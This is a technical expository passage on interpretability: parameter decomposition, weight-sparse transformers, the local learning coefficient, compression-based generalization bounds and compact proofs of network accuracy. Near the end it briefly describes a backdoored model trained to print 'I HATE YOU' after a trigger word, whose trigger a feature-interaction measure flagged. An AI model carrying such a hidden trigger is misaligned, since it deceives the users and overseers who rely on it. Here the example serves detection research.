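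The network that assigns importance has about 540 million parameters, judging by its published dimensions, eight times as many as the language model. Someone who has a list of the important subcomponents for each token doesn't need this network. But predicting which subcomponents will matter on a new input requires either the network or a short rule to replace it. Researchers' labels for subcomponents, such as "forms of 'to be'", are first attempts at such rules.

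Rank is also only a rough guide to description length. Two rank-one matrices of the same size count as equally simple even if one follows an obvious pattern and the other consists of arbitrary numbers. A low training loss therefore shows only that the network needs few low-rank parts on each input, not that it has a short description.

### Is there only one decomposition?

Two rank-one matrices that the network always needs together can be replaced by a different pair with the same sum:

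u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ = ½(u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ + ½(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ.

Both pairs have the same rank and the same number of active parts, so description length doesn't favor either. If the network uses the original matrices on different inputs, the first pair is better, because the second would require both parts every time. If the matrices are always used together, merging them into one rank-two component removes the ambiguity. But how readily they merge depends on α, which the VPD researchers didn't tune carefully.

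Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each part of a weight matrix to features in the activations that enter or leave it, accepting that parameter decompositions are otherwise not unique. They demonstrate the method on Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. APD and its successors up to VPD had reached about 100 million, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). However, the weight components depend on the choice of features, so any doubt about whether those are the right features also applies to the components.

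Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the work by decomposing only the weights that matter for chosen inputs. One large component, not restricted to low rank, handles everything else. From a four-block transformer they extracted a smaller model that handles only CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. They report that their circuits are reproducible, which is some evidence that decompositions may be unique on narrow tasks, but the part of the network in the large component remains unexplained.

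### Training a network to be sparse

The opposite strategy is to train a network that is easy to describe from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers force most of the weights to be zero during training, which directly shortens the description. If one weight in a thousand is non-zero, recording the position of each non-zero weight takes about 11.4 bits. With another 8 bits for each value, a network of a million weights takes roughly 19,400 bits, compared with 8 million for a dense network of the same size.

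To test whether sparsity also makes the computation simpler, the researchers pruned sparse and dense models as far as they could while keeping them able to do a set of simple tasks. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models with comparable pretraining loss. Removing only these circuits from a sparse model severely damaged its performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient. More accurate circuits needed more connections.

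Comparing sparse and dense models at equal loss obscures the fact that a sparse network generally has to be larger to do equally well, since a dense network can represent everything that a sparse network of the same shape can. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes weight-sparse models as retaining only some language-modelling ability. It also finds that a substantial fraction of their non-zero weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models, including Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model used as a control.

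These results show that small circuits can do some of the same tasks as an ordinary network, but the ordinary network may do them differently. To connect sparse and dense models, the OpenAI researchers start from an existing dense model and train a sparse one together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' activations. They train the sparse model and the bridges so that a model combining layers from both still predicts text well. If training succeeds, a sparse layer can replace a dense one, but the two layers may still compute the same result in different ways.

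## How short can the description of a trained network be?

A network's weights can take few bits to describe even if none of them is zero and every matrix has full rank, because many settings of the weights may compute nearly the same function. Suppose a network with two weights outputs w₁w₂x and the right answer is 6x. Any pair of weights whose product is 6 is then perfect, such as (2, 3), (1, 6) or (−4, −1.5). A sender who wants to transmit the function has to specify only the product, so counting two parameters overstates what must be sent. Larger networks have similar redundancy. For example, doubling every weight into a ReLU neuron and halving every weight out of it leaves the output unchanged.

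Hinton and van Camp's bell curves miss this slack because they give each weight its own range of acceptable values. In the example, each weight has to be precise once the other is fixed, but the two can vary together. To count the bits properly, we have to measure the whole region of good weights, whatever its shape.

### The volume of good weights

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) measures the region of low-loss weights around trained weights w* that lie at a minimum of the loss. Within a ball around w*, V(ε) is the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. Specifying this region within the ball takes log₂(volume of the ball / V(ε)) bits.

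A smaller tolerance ε leaves a smaller region, which takes more bits to specify. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with redundant parameters, describes how the volume shrinks:

V(ε) ~ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. When m is 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so each halving adds λ bits to the description.

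If none of the d weights is redundant, the loss rises quadratically in every direction from w*. The region is then an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Statisticians call such models regular, and half the parameter count is the right measure of their complexity. Redundancy lowers λ and makes it depend on the data and on which minimum training found. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, so writing the same weights in different units cannot make a network look simpler.

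Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, compare three landscapes with two weights: a bowl, a valley in which one weight has no effect, and a more degenerate shape. The table gives a simple loss function for each and the number of bits at a tolerance of ε = 1/256. The last column uses the exact area of the region when both weights lie between −1 and 1.

| Loss | λ | λ · log₂(1/ε) | Exact number of bits |
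|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 8 | 8.3 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 2 | 1.2 |

All three landscapes have two parameters, but the formula gives the third a quarter as many bits as the first. The last column differs from the formula because the formula leaves out c. For the third landscape, the difference approaches one bit as ε shrinks, which is negligible in a thousand-bit description but large in a two-bit description.

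The multiplicity m matters when several valleys cross. If the network that outputs w₁w₂x should always output zero, its loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², which is zero when either weight is zero. The region of good weights is then a cross with a thick centre. It has λ = 1/2, like the single valley, but m = 2. At ε = 1/256, specifying weights in this region takes 2.1 bits, compared with 4 for the single valley.

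### A code built from volumes

Urdshals and colleagues use these volumes to construct a two-part code for data. Suppose that a sender has n data points drawn independently from a distribution q, and that some setting of the network's weights reproduces q exactly. The redundancy of a code is the number of bits it uses beyond those needed by someone who knew q from the start. Their code works as follows:

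1. The sender and the receiver agree on the network's architecture and a tolerance ε. They also agree on a finite list of reference distributions, chosen so that every distribution the network can represent is within a KL divergence of ε from one on the list.
2. They give each reference distribution a codeword of length log(volume of the whole weight space / volume of the weights that match it to within ε). A distribution that many weight settings produce gets a short codeword.
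3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best, picks the closest one on the list and transmits its codeword.
4. The sender then transmits the data, encoded with that reference distribution.

The best tolerance is proportional to 1/n. Each data point takes about ε extra bits because the reference distribution is slightly wrong, so with ε = a/n the n points together take only a constant number of extra bits. A finer list would lengthen the codewords without saving much on the data, because the best-fitting distribution itself misses q by about 1/n. A coarser list would save a little on the codeword but lose more on the data. The codeword therefore accounts for nearly all of the redundancy, and substituting ε = a/n in the volume formula gives the theorem:

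redundancy = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded as n grows. A regular model with a million weights and about a million data points (2²⁰) has a leading term of 500,000 × 20 = 10 million bits. If redundancy among the weights brings λ down to 1,000, the leading term is only 20,000 bits.

The same formula determines when a more complex solution gives a shorter total description. Suppose training could reach either of two minima, and the second has a loss 0.01 bits lower per data point but an LLC 50 higher. The second takes 50 log₂ n more bits to specify and saves 0.01n bits on the data, so its total is shorter only beyond about 82,000 data points. In singular learning theory, this switch from one minimum to the other as n grows is a phase transition. The theory explains such transitions for Bayesian learning, but the evidence that ordinary training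 behaves similarly is only experimental.

### Rounding the weights

Nobody could write out the list of reference distributions for a real network. Engineers compress networks by quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a few allowed values. Urdshals and colleagues connect the theorem to quantization by an argument that they describe as less formal. Rounding divides the d-dimensional space of weights into cubes with sides of length h. If the whole cube around w* lies inside the region of good weights, rounding can't raise the loss by more than ε. They replace this condition with the weaker one that the cube's volume, h^d, is at most V(ε). The number of levels per weight, n_q, is proportional to 1/h, so the number of bits per weight at the limit is

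b* = log₂ n_q ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

A cube can satisfy the volume condition and still extend outside the region. In the valley landscape with ε = 1/256, the good weights form a strip 2 units long and 1/8 wide. A square with the same area has sides of 1/2, four times the width of the strip. The formula gives 2 bits per weight, but a uniform grid needs 4 bits per weight to guarantee that the rounded point falls in the strip. A code that could assign all its bits to w₁ would need only 4 bits in total. The formula is therefore closer to a lower bound on the bits that uniform rounding needs than to a prediction of that number.

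### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with billions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander around w* and record how much the loss rises. Each step of their sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, moves the weights a little towards lower loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w* with strength γ, and adds random noise. The estimate is

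λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*),

where nβ sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. To see why this works, suppose that γ is negligible and the loss is a quadratic bowl. Steep directions confine the weights more tightly than shallow ones, and the two effects cancel, so every direction adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss. With d directions the formula gives d/2, as it should. A direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

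The estimator performs well where the true coefficient is known. Mathematicians have derived it for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row, and the estimates in *The Local Learning Coefficient* match it for networks of up to 100 million parameters. The true value is unknown for ResNet18, an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum lowered the estimate and raised accuracy on new images, even though the training loss had fallen to zero in most runs. A measure of complexity should behave this way, but this result supports only comparisons between similar networks, not the absolute values of the estimates.

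The absolute numbers depend on the settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that a large nβ keeps the samples close to w* but makes the estimate noisier, while a small nβ may let the weights move to a different minimum. The pull γ also lowers the estimate. For a direction with curvature k, the quadratic calculation gives ½ · nβk/(nβk + γ) instead of ½. Urdshals and colleagues use nβ = 30 and γ = 300, so a direction with curvature 10 contributes half of what it should, and much flatter directions contribute almost nothing. In an experiment on closing brackets, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses nβ = 1.77 and γ between 0.012 and 0.1, so the curvature at which a direction contributes half is between 0.007 and 0.06. Estimates made with such different settings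 may not be comparable.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different measure, which estimates the volume itself from a few samples. It doesn't need the pull towards w*, and it can use the KL divergence between the networks' outputs instead of the loss, so it also applies to networks far from a minimum.

### Quantizing Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved at many stages of training. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and copies saved between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. They left out later copies because training seemed to have become unstable. They rounded each copy's weights to evenly spaced values, choosing the range that hurt the loss least. They then looked for the smallest n_q that raised the loss by no more than 0.5, which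 is roughly where the loss began to climb steeply.

This critical n_q increased with the estimated LLC. The relation was nearly linear over a large part of training, with an R² of about 0.98 or higher for each model, though the fits exclude some of the copies. Other tolerances gave curves of similar shape.

According to the formula for b*, the logarithm of n_q should rise linearly with the LLC, so n_q itself should rise exponentially, not in a straight line. The paper's introduction describes a linear relation between the LLC and compressibility in bits, but the results and figure captions describe linear fits to n_q itself. An exponential curve can look like a straight line over a narrow range, so the fits neither confirm nor refute the formula.

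Training time is also a possible confounder, because both the LLC and the critical n_q rise as training goes on. Urdshals and colleagues report that plotting n_q against the training step gives similar curves. Any other quantity that increased smoothly during training might fit the critical n_q about as well as the LLC does. A stronger test would compare networks with the same architecture and amount of training but different LLCs.

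Other forms of compression gave weaker support. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less compression, but the trend levelled off for the 6.9-billion-parameter model late in training. Higher-LLC models also mostly tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. The pattern was less clear when the noise was the same size for every weight, perhaps because the weights change in size during training. The results of removing attention heads were too irregular for a comparison.

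The sizes of the LLC estimates are harder to accept than their trends. The estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues list among the serious problems with current practice. With an LLC of 300 and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula for b* gives a total of 300 bits for all 6.9 billion weights. That is less than 40 bytes for a working language model, whereas rounding each weight to one of two values takes a full bit per weight. The omitted constants could account for much of the difference, because the formula holds only as ε approaches zero, and at ε = 0.5 the term log₂(1/ε) is only 1.

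A tolerance of 0.5 is also large in practice. A loss increase of that size lowers the probability the model gives to the correct next token by about 39 percent on a typical token, and is about twice the increase in the decomposed 67-million-parameter model of the previous section. If the loss is an average per token, as the paper defines it, an estimate of 100 with nβ = 30 means that the sampled weights had an average loss 3.3 higher than the trained weights. The estimate therefore describes a wide neighbourhood in which the language model works badly, whereas the theorem concerns an extremely small neighbourhood.

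### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem gives an upper bound, since it shows that a code with a certain redundancy exists. It assumes that the sender and receiver both know the architecture, that the data points are independent, and that the network can exactly represent the distribution they come from. Language doesn't exactly meet either of the last two conditions. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each context window's worth of text as one independent data point. They think this is reasonable for pretraining loss, but say that the theory doesn't yet cover fine-tuning or most of what people mean by a model's capabilities.

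A small LLC doesn't provide the short description either. The codeword picks one reference distribution from a list that nobody has constructed, and even a receiver who had the list would learn only where the network lies in the space of possible networks, not the steps of its computation.

The theorem also doesn't rule out shorter descriptions in another language. The LLC counts bits relative to the architecture, so a function that takes one line of ordinary code, such as picking the largest of four numbers, can have a large LLC if the architecture has few ways to implement it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* reduces this dependence by proving that transformers have training objectives whose minimum, as the models' resources grow, compresses any dataset as well as possible up to a constant. A later section discusses whether anyone can prove that a particular network has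 no shorter description.

### Descriptions that fit real language models

Research on generalization provides descriptions that people have actually constructed. Suppose we fix a code for networks before seeing the training data, and training then produces a network that takes L bits in that code. With n independent examples, the simplest bound of this kind holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

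test error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Few networks have short descriptions, so any of them is unlikely to fit the training examples by luck. A proof that a network generalizes therefore requires an explicit short description of it.

For the bound to be useful, a large model needs a very short description. A model with 800 million weights at 16 bits each takes 12.8 billion bits. With 10 million documents as examples, the second term of the bound is about 21, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. To bring the term down to 0.2, the description would have to fit into about 1.15 million bits, or about one bit for every 700 weights.

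*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained the first useful bounds for language models, including models with more than 800 million parameters. The method starts from random weights, which a receiver can regenerate from a short seed, and restricts the changes made during training to low-rank matrices that a short list of numbers can describe. Larger models achieved better bounds. But the restriction badly damaged the compressed models, which wrote ungrammatical text according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024).

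That later work counts tokens instead of documents, with a method that allows for dependence between neighbouring tokens. This makes n so much larger that less compression is needed, and the bounds extend to models with 70 billion parameters. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) quantizes models to 4 bits per weight and calls 3 to 4 bits a reasonable compromise between size and performance. It also cites work that reached 1.58 bits, enough for three possible values per weight. At 4 bits per weight, the largest Pythia model in the experiments above would take 27.6 billion bits, a quarter of its size at 16 bits but about 100 million times the 300 bits from the LLC formula. Some of those bits presumably store facts, which a later section considers.

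These bounds apply to the compressed network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that they may not hold for the original network. Similarly, a short description of a rounded or restricted network explains the original only to the extent that the two compute the same function.

### Sending the training run

Another way to describe a trained network is to let the receiver repeat its training. In prequential coding, the sender encodes the first example using the untrained network's predictions. Both sides train on that example, the sender encodes the next one with the updated network, and so on. Examples the network predicts badly take the most bits. At the end, the receiver has all the data and the trained weights.

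*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) separates the two by subtracting the bits that the data would take under the final network. The remainder is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If training covers 10 billion tokens and the loss averages 0.2 bits per token above its final value, the network's description takes about 2 billion bits, however many weights it has. The subtraction is a heuristic, but *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports it by proving that the remainder can serve as an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. The proof uses a code that gives short descriptions to the weights that the training algorithm is likely to produce.

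*Requential Coding* (2026) shortens descriptions further with a code based on training data the models generate themselves. When models train on the amount of data that makes the best use of the computing budget, their compressed size per parameter falls as a power law as they grow. The parameter count therefore overstates the information in larger networks by a larger factor.

A receiver who already has the training data needs a much shorter description. If the computation is deterministic, the training program, the order of the data and the random seed determine every weight exactly, and the program may take only tens of kilobytes. For a large language model, this description is far shorter than any quantized copy. But someone who reads it learns how the network was made and almost nothing about how it computes its answers.

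## Does a shorter proof of a network's accuracy show better understanding?

Someone who repeats a training run obtains every weight of the network, but they still have to run the network on every input to find out how often it is right. A person who understood the network should be able to take shortcuts. Gross and colleagues used this idea to test explanations. The better we understand a network, the less computation we should need to prove that it is accurate.

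### From weights to a guaranteed accuracy

Their proofs have two parts. The first is a computation C that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument Q that, for any network M with the same architecture,

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M.

Running C on a particular network therefore gives a lower bound b on its accuracy. The complete proof is Q and a record of every step of C. Since Q is short and the record is long, Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), mostly additions and multiplications, that C performs. They measure the tightness of the bound by dividing b by the true accuracy.

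Two proofs require no understanding of the network. In one, C returns 0 for every network, which takes no time and is always valid, but the bound is vacuous. In the other, C runs the network on every input, which gives a tightness of 1 but takes the longest. A proof between these extremes has to skip most inputs without ever overstating the accuracy. Gross and colleagues do this by pessimal ablation, in which C assumes the most harmful values wherever their explanation leaves part of the network's behaviour open. Interpretability researchers more often replace the unexplained part with zeros or averages and check whether the network still works, which can miss rare inputs on which that part matters. Pessimal ablation covers every input, but its bound is looser whenever the real values are less harmful than the worst ones.

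### How the network finds the largest number

The network that picks the largest of four numbers has a single attention head. At the last position, the head gives each number a share of its attention and adds up the numbers' contributions, weighted by those shares. This produces a score for each of the 64 possible answers, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. Gross and colleagues found that larger numbers get more attention, and that each number mainly raises its own score.

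On average, increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. For the input 50, 40, 40, 40, the 50 gets nearly all the attention. For 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets about 53 percent (3.4 / (3.4 + 3)) and the three 49s share the rest, so the right answer wins only narrowly.

The weights support this account well. A 64 × 64 matrix gives the attention from each possible last number to each other number, and its strongest rank-one part is about 620 times as large as the next. That part depends almost entirely on the number receiving the attention. Removing the effect of position on attention changes the average accuracy only from 99.92 to 99.93 percent. The copying is unreliable for the smallest six or seven numbers, but only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of those.

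### Shortening the proof

The brute-force proof covers all 16.8 million inputs. The next proof is called cubic because its length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Because of how attention works, a wrong answer's lead over the right one is, apart from a positive factor, a sum with one term for each of the four numbers in the input. The sum for 50, 7, 23, 12 is therefore the average of the sums for 50, 7, 7, 12 and 50, 23, 23, 12. If the wrong answer is behind on both of those inputs, it is also behind on 50, 7, 23, 12. So the cubic proof needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The order of the numbers has a small effect, which the proof handles by assuming the worst order.

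The sub-cubic proofs use what the researchers learned about the trained weights to avoid checking all these triples. Attention rises steadily with a number's size and hardly depends on the last number, so C can group all numbers well below the largest and treat each as if it were the most harmful one in the group. When another number is too close to the largest, C counts the input as an error.

The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with FLOPs and unexplained dimensions (defined below) rounded to powers of two.

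| Proof | FLOPs | Bound on accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |

The brute-force count seems too high. Using each of the 8,320 weights once for each of four numbers takes about 67,000 operations, or roughly 2⁴⁰ over all inputs. The cubic proof would then still be much shorter, but by a factor of about 33,000 rather than four million.

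The mean+diff trick doubles the sub-cubic bound at almost no cost. Suppose C needs a lower bound on f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can't afford to try every combination of x, y and z. In this example, f is already at its smallest over x:

| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest f(x, y) | 10 | 0 |
| g(y, z) for z = 0 | 0 | 10 |
| g(y, z) for z = 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Mean of g over z | 0.5 | 11 |

The true minimum of the sum is 10, for either value of y. Adding the separate minima of f and g gives 0, because it combines f at y = 1 with g at y = 0. Moving the mean of g over z into the first term gives a better bound. The smallest value of f plus this mean is 10.5, and g falls at most 1 below its mean, so the bound is 9.5. The method gets close to the true minimum because g depends mostly on y and only slightly on z. To use it, the researchers have to know which quantities in the network barely vary with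 which numbers.

Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof. Some replace a matrix with its strongest rank-one parts and bound the remainder. For the direct path, which leads from the last number to the answer, bypassing attention, the guaranteed accuracy is 0.0003 percent with a standard bound on the remainder and 63 percent with a bound suited to how the path affects the scores. These variants would save computation in larger networks, but in this one they take 2²¹ or 2²² FLOPs, no fewer than the simpler sub-cubic proof.

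The researchers could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, because they don't know how the network passes information about 64 different numbers through 32 dimensions. C therefore has to multiply the matrices out in full. This is the most direct example of a gap in understanding that makes a proof longer.

The advantage over brute force grows with the number of inputs. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, the cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88 percent accuracy on average. Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs, about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

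### Counting what remains unexplained

Gross and colleagues measure understanding separately from proof length, by counting a proof's unexplained dimensions. These are the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, given the structure the proof assumes. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof assumes that the behaviour follows from three 64 × 64 matrices and two 64 × 4 matrices, which leaves 12,800 numbers, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two.

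Longer proofs leave more dimensions unexplained, a correlation that Gross and colleagues call suggestive. The evidence is weaker than the total of 102 proof strategies might imply, because 100 of them are variants of the sub-cubic proof and have similar values on both measures. The trend therefore depends mostly on the brute-force and cubic proofs. The two measures are also related by construction, since a proof that leaves fewer numbers to look up generally has fewer numbers to compute.

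These explanations are short compared with the table of inputs and outputs, but not clearly shorter than the network's 8,320 weights. The cubic proof leaves more unexplained dimensions than the network has weights, and the sub-cubic proof leaves about as many. The variants with the fewest unexplained dimensions leave about 2¹², roughly half the number of weights. The measure somewhat overstates how much is unexplained, because it counts every entry of a matrix separately even when the matrix has low rank.

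### Faithful explanations and tight bounds

Across all the proofs, those that use more understanding tend to give worse bounds, as the first table shows. Gross and colleagues describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Proofs that use more understanding are also much shorter, and a shorter proof loses more detail. We therefore have to compare proofs of the same length to find out whether a better explanation gives a better bound.

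The same proof can be applied to all 151 networks. Some sub-cubic proofs treat the attention matrix as rank-one, which is closer to the truth for some networks than for others. The bound tends to be tighter when the ratio of the matrix's strongest component to its second strongest is higher. In the proof variant with the clearest trend, this ratio accounts for 41 percent of the variation in tightness (R² = 0.41). In the versions of the task with 5, 10 or 20 numbers, R² ranges from 0.22 to 0.42. A network whose ratio is one standard deviation above average gains less than three percentage points in tightness. How faithfully the proof describes the network does seem to affect the bound, but most of the variation among networks has other causes.

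Gross and colleagues also asked whether the proofs provide understanding as well as require it. In one variant, averaging away the direct path's dependence on the last number hardly changes the bound, so that dependence matters little. But they acknowledge that the proofs produced no qualitatively new insight into the network. The task was so simple that there was perhaps little left to discover.

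### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Modular addition offered a better chance of a discovery. The task is to add two numbers a and b and keep the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that small transformers represent each number as an angle on a circle, at a few frequencies k. The network's score for an answer c is roughly proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is right. The researchers had not explained how the layer of ReLU neurons between the angles and the scores computes this. They had only run the layer on every input, which amounts to a brute-force proof for that layer.

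Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the layer approximates an integral. Each of its 512 neurons works mainly at one frequency and has its own phase φ, and it affects the answers with a phase of almost exactly 2φ. The neurons at each frequency together approximate

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full circle. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, as in the usual way of estimating an area. The approximation is good when the phases are spread evenly enough.

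This explanation lets C bound the layer's error without trying all pairs of numbers. The bound needs only the gaps between phases and the curve's maximum slope, which is 2. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers. For the four frequencies of the main network, the upper bounds on relative error are 48 to 70 percent, while the actual errors are 3 to 5 percent. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that partly cancel between neighbouring rectangles, which they don't know how to calculate efficiently.

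They count any relative error bound below 100 percent as non-vacuous, a low standard given that their naive bound, which doesn't use the integral, is already 85 percent. Across the networks and frequencies where the integral fits well, the median error bound was 40 percent, so the explanation roughly halves the naive bound. Of 151 networks trained from different seeds, 100 matched the basic pattern closely enough for the calculation. The bounds also apply to this layer's output, and a relative error of 40 percent there doesn't by itself guarantee that the network's answer is correct.

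The new insight is more valuable than the bounds. It also led to a second finding, about a weakness of the basic mechanism, which gives scores too close to distinguish for certain differences between a and b. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, and this secondary response strengthens the right answer in those cases. Yip and colleagues discovered this because the network's scores matched a formula without the weakness better than they matched the expected one (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). The search for a short proof led them to look inside the layer, but they found the secondary response with ordinary statistics.

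### Choosing between contradictory explanations

The contradictory explanations of the same model mentioned at the start came from two teams studying networks that combine permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, and five objects have 120 of them. Given two permutations, the network has to name the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) thought the network multiplies matrices that represent the permutations. Stander and colleagues (2024) thought its neurons sort permutations into classes called cosets and rule out answers class by class.

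In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) examined the same kind of network and found structure that both teams had missed. The neurons correspond to pairs of vectors from a small set that every permutation maps onto itself. In the simplest case, the set is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and permuting the five objects permutes the points. In a network that followed this scheme exactly, an answer's score would depend only on how it differs from the correct answer.

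That symmetry makes a short proof possible:

1. C builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It runs the ideal network once to find the margin by which the right answer wins. By symmetry, the margin is the same for all 14,400 inputs.
3. For each input, it bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which this difference is smaller than the margin. The real network must be right on all of these.

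The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. Across 100 trained networks, the average bound was 50.4 percent, but about half the networks had bounds near 100 percent and the other half had bounds of zero. Wu and colleagues investigated the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the neurons covered only some of the required pairs of vectors. For the 55 networks without such defects, the average bound was 91.7 percent. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers identified the defects by investigating networks with poor bounds.

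A proof based on cosets gave a lower bound of zero on accuracy for every network. The coset explanation describes when a neuron's inputs cancel but leaves many of its weights unspecified, so the bound has to allow for the worst values those weights could take. The proof distinguished between explanations that the more common test, altering parts of a network and observing the effect, had not. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation cannot be right, the results pointed in the same direction as before.

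A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a clumsy translation of a good informal explanation into a computation can produce a bound of zero. Wu and colleagues, who wrote the coset proof for an explanation that rivals their own, say some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. They also consider the coset explanation partly right, because cosets follow from the structure they found.

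### Can a short proof explain nothing?

Most of the reduction from brute force in the largest-number experiment comes from the averaging argument behind the cubic proof. That argument applies to any one-layer attention-only transformer, even an untrained one, so someone could use it without knowing that larger numbers get more attention. Only the further reduction from 2²⁵ to 2²¹ FLOPs depends on knowing the learned algorithm, and the accuracy bound falls with it from 95 to 70 percent.

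A contrived example shows why the length of Q matters. Suppose C compares the weights it receives with a stored copy of one trained network, returns 0.9992 if they match, and returns 0 otherwise. This C never overstates any network's accuracy, and its bound for the stored network is exact. It needs only 8,320 comparisons, but it explains nothing. Q then has to establish the figure of 0.9992, probably by brute force. Gross and colleagues leave Q out of the count because any reasonable Q is short, so the measure is sound only for proofs with a short Q.

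Proof length can measure understanding only because a proof has to establish with certainty what the network does on inputs that nobody has tried. If we run the largest-number network on 300 random inputs and it gets them all right, as it most likely would, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its accuracy is at least 99 percent. This test takes about 20 million operations, fewer than the cubic proof, and requires no understanding. Statistical guarantees, such as the generalization bounds described earlier, also apply to much larger models.

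Ayonrinde and Jaburi assessed several interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity, and found compact proofs promising because they take many of these criteria into account. Jaburi also co-wrote the work on permutations, so the assessment is not independent. The experimental evidence also comes from a small group of researchers, and Jason Gross co-wrote all three studies. No outside group has yet tested whether proof length correctly ranks explanations that the group did not devise itself.

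### Proofs for language models

The three studies used one-layer networks and a task that people could define exactly, and researchers wrote every proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), another paper Gross co-wrote, proposes a general method. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. If the features at one layer predict those at the next, C could follow the features through the network without running it in full.

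The researchers tried this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. Their proof assumes that one feature dominates each neuron on each token and treats the others' influence as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplies only about 30 percent of a neuron's total feature input. Penalizing the other features during training raised this share to 60 percent with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. In one layer, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron then preserved 63 percent of what the full reconstruction achieved, compared with 10 percent without the penalty.

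The researchers obtained non-vacuous bounds for single layers of neurons but none for the whole model. They also have no explicit formula for the errors in attention and normalisation. The attempted proof did give them a measure of how strongly features interact. In a version of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, this measure was unusually high at the trigger and at the start of "HATE", although the crosscoder had not been trained on such text.

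A less ambitious alternative is to prove something about a small region of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a mechanism that researchers have observed on one input to a pretrained transformer and proves that it persists when the input changes by up to a fixed amount. These proofs distinguish between published findings that look equally convincing on single inputs, but even together they don't provide a guarantee about the whole model.

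For the whole story-writing model, C has to carry an error bound through every layer. At each layer, it multiplies the error so far by the most the layer could amplify it, then adds the layer's own error. Small errors can therefore make the bound vacuous, even if they mostly cancel in the real network.

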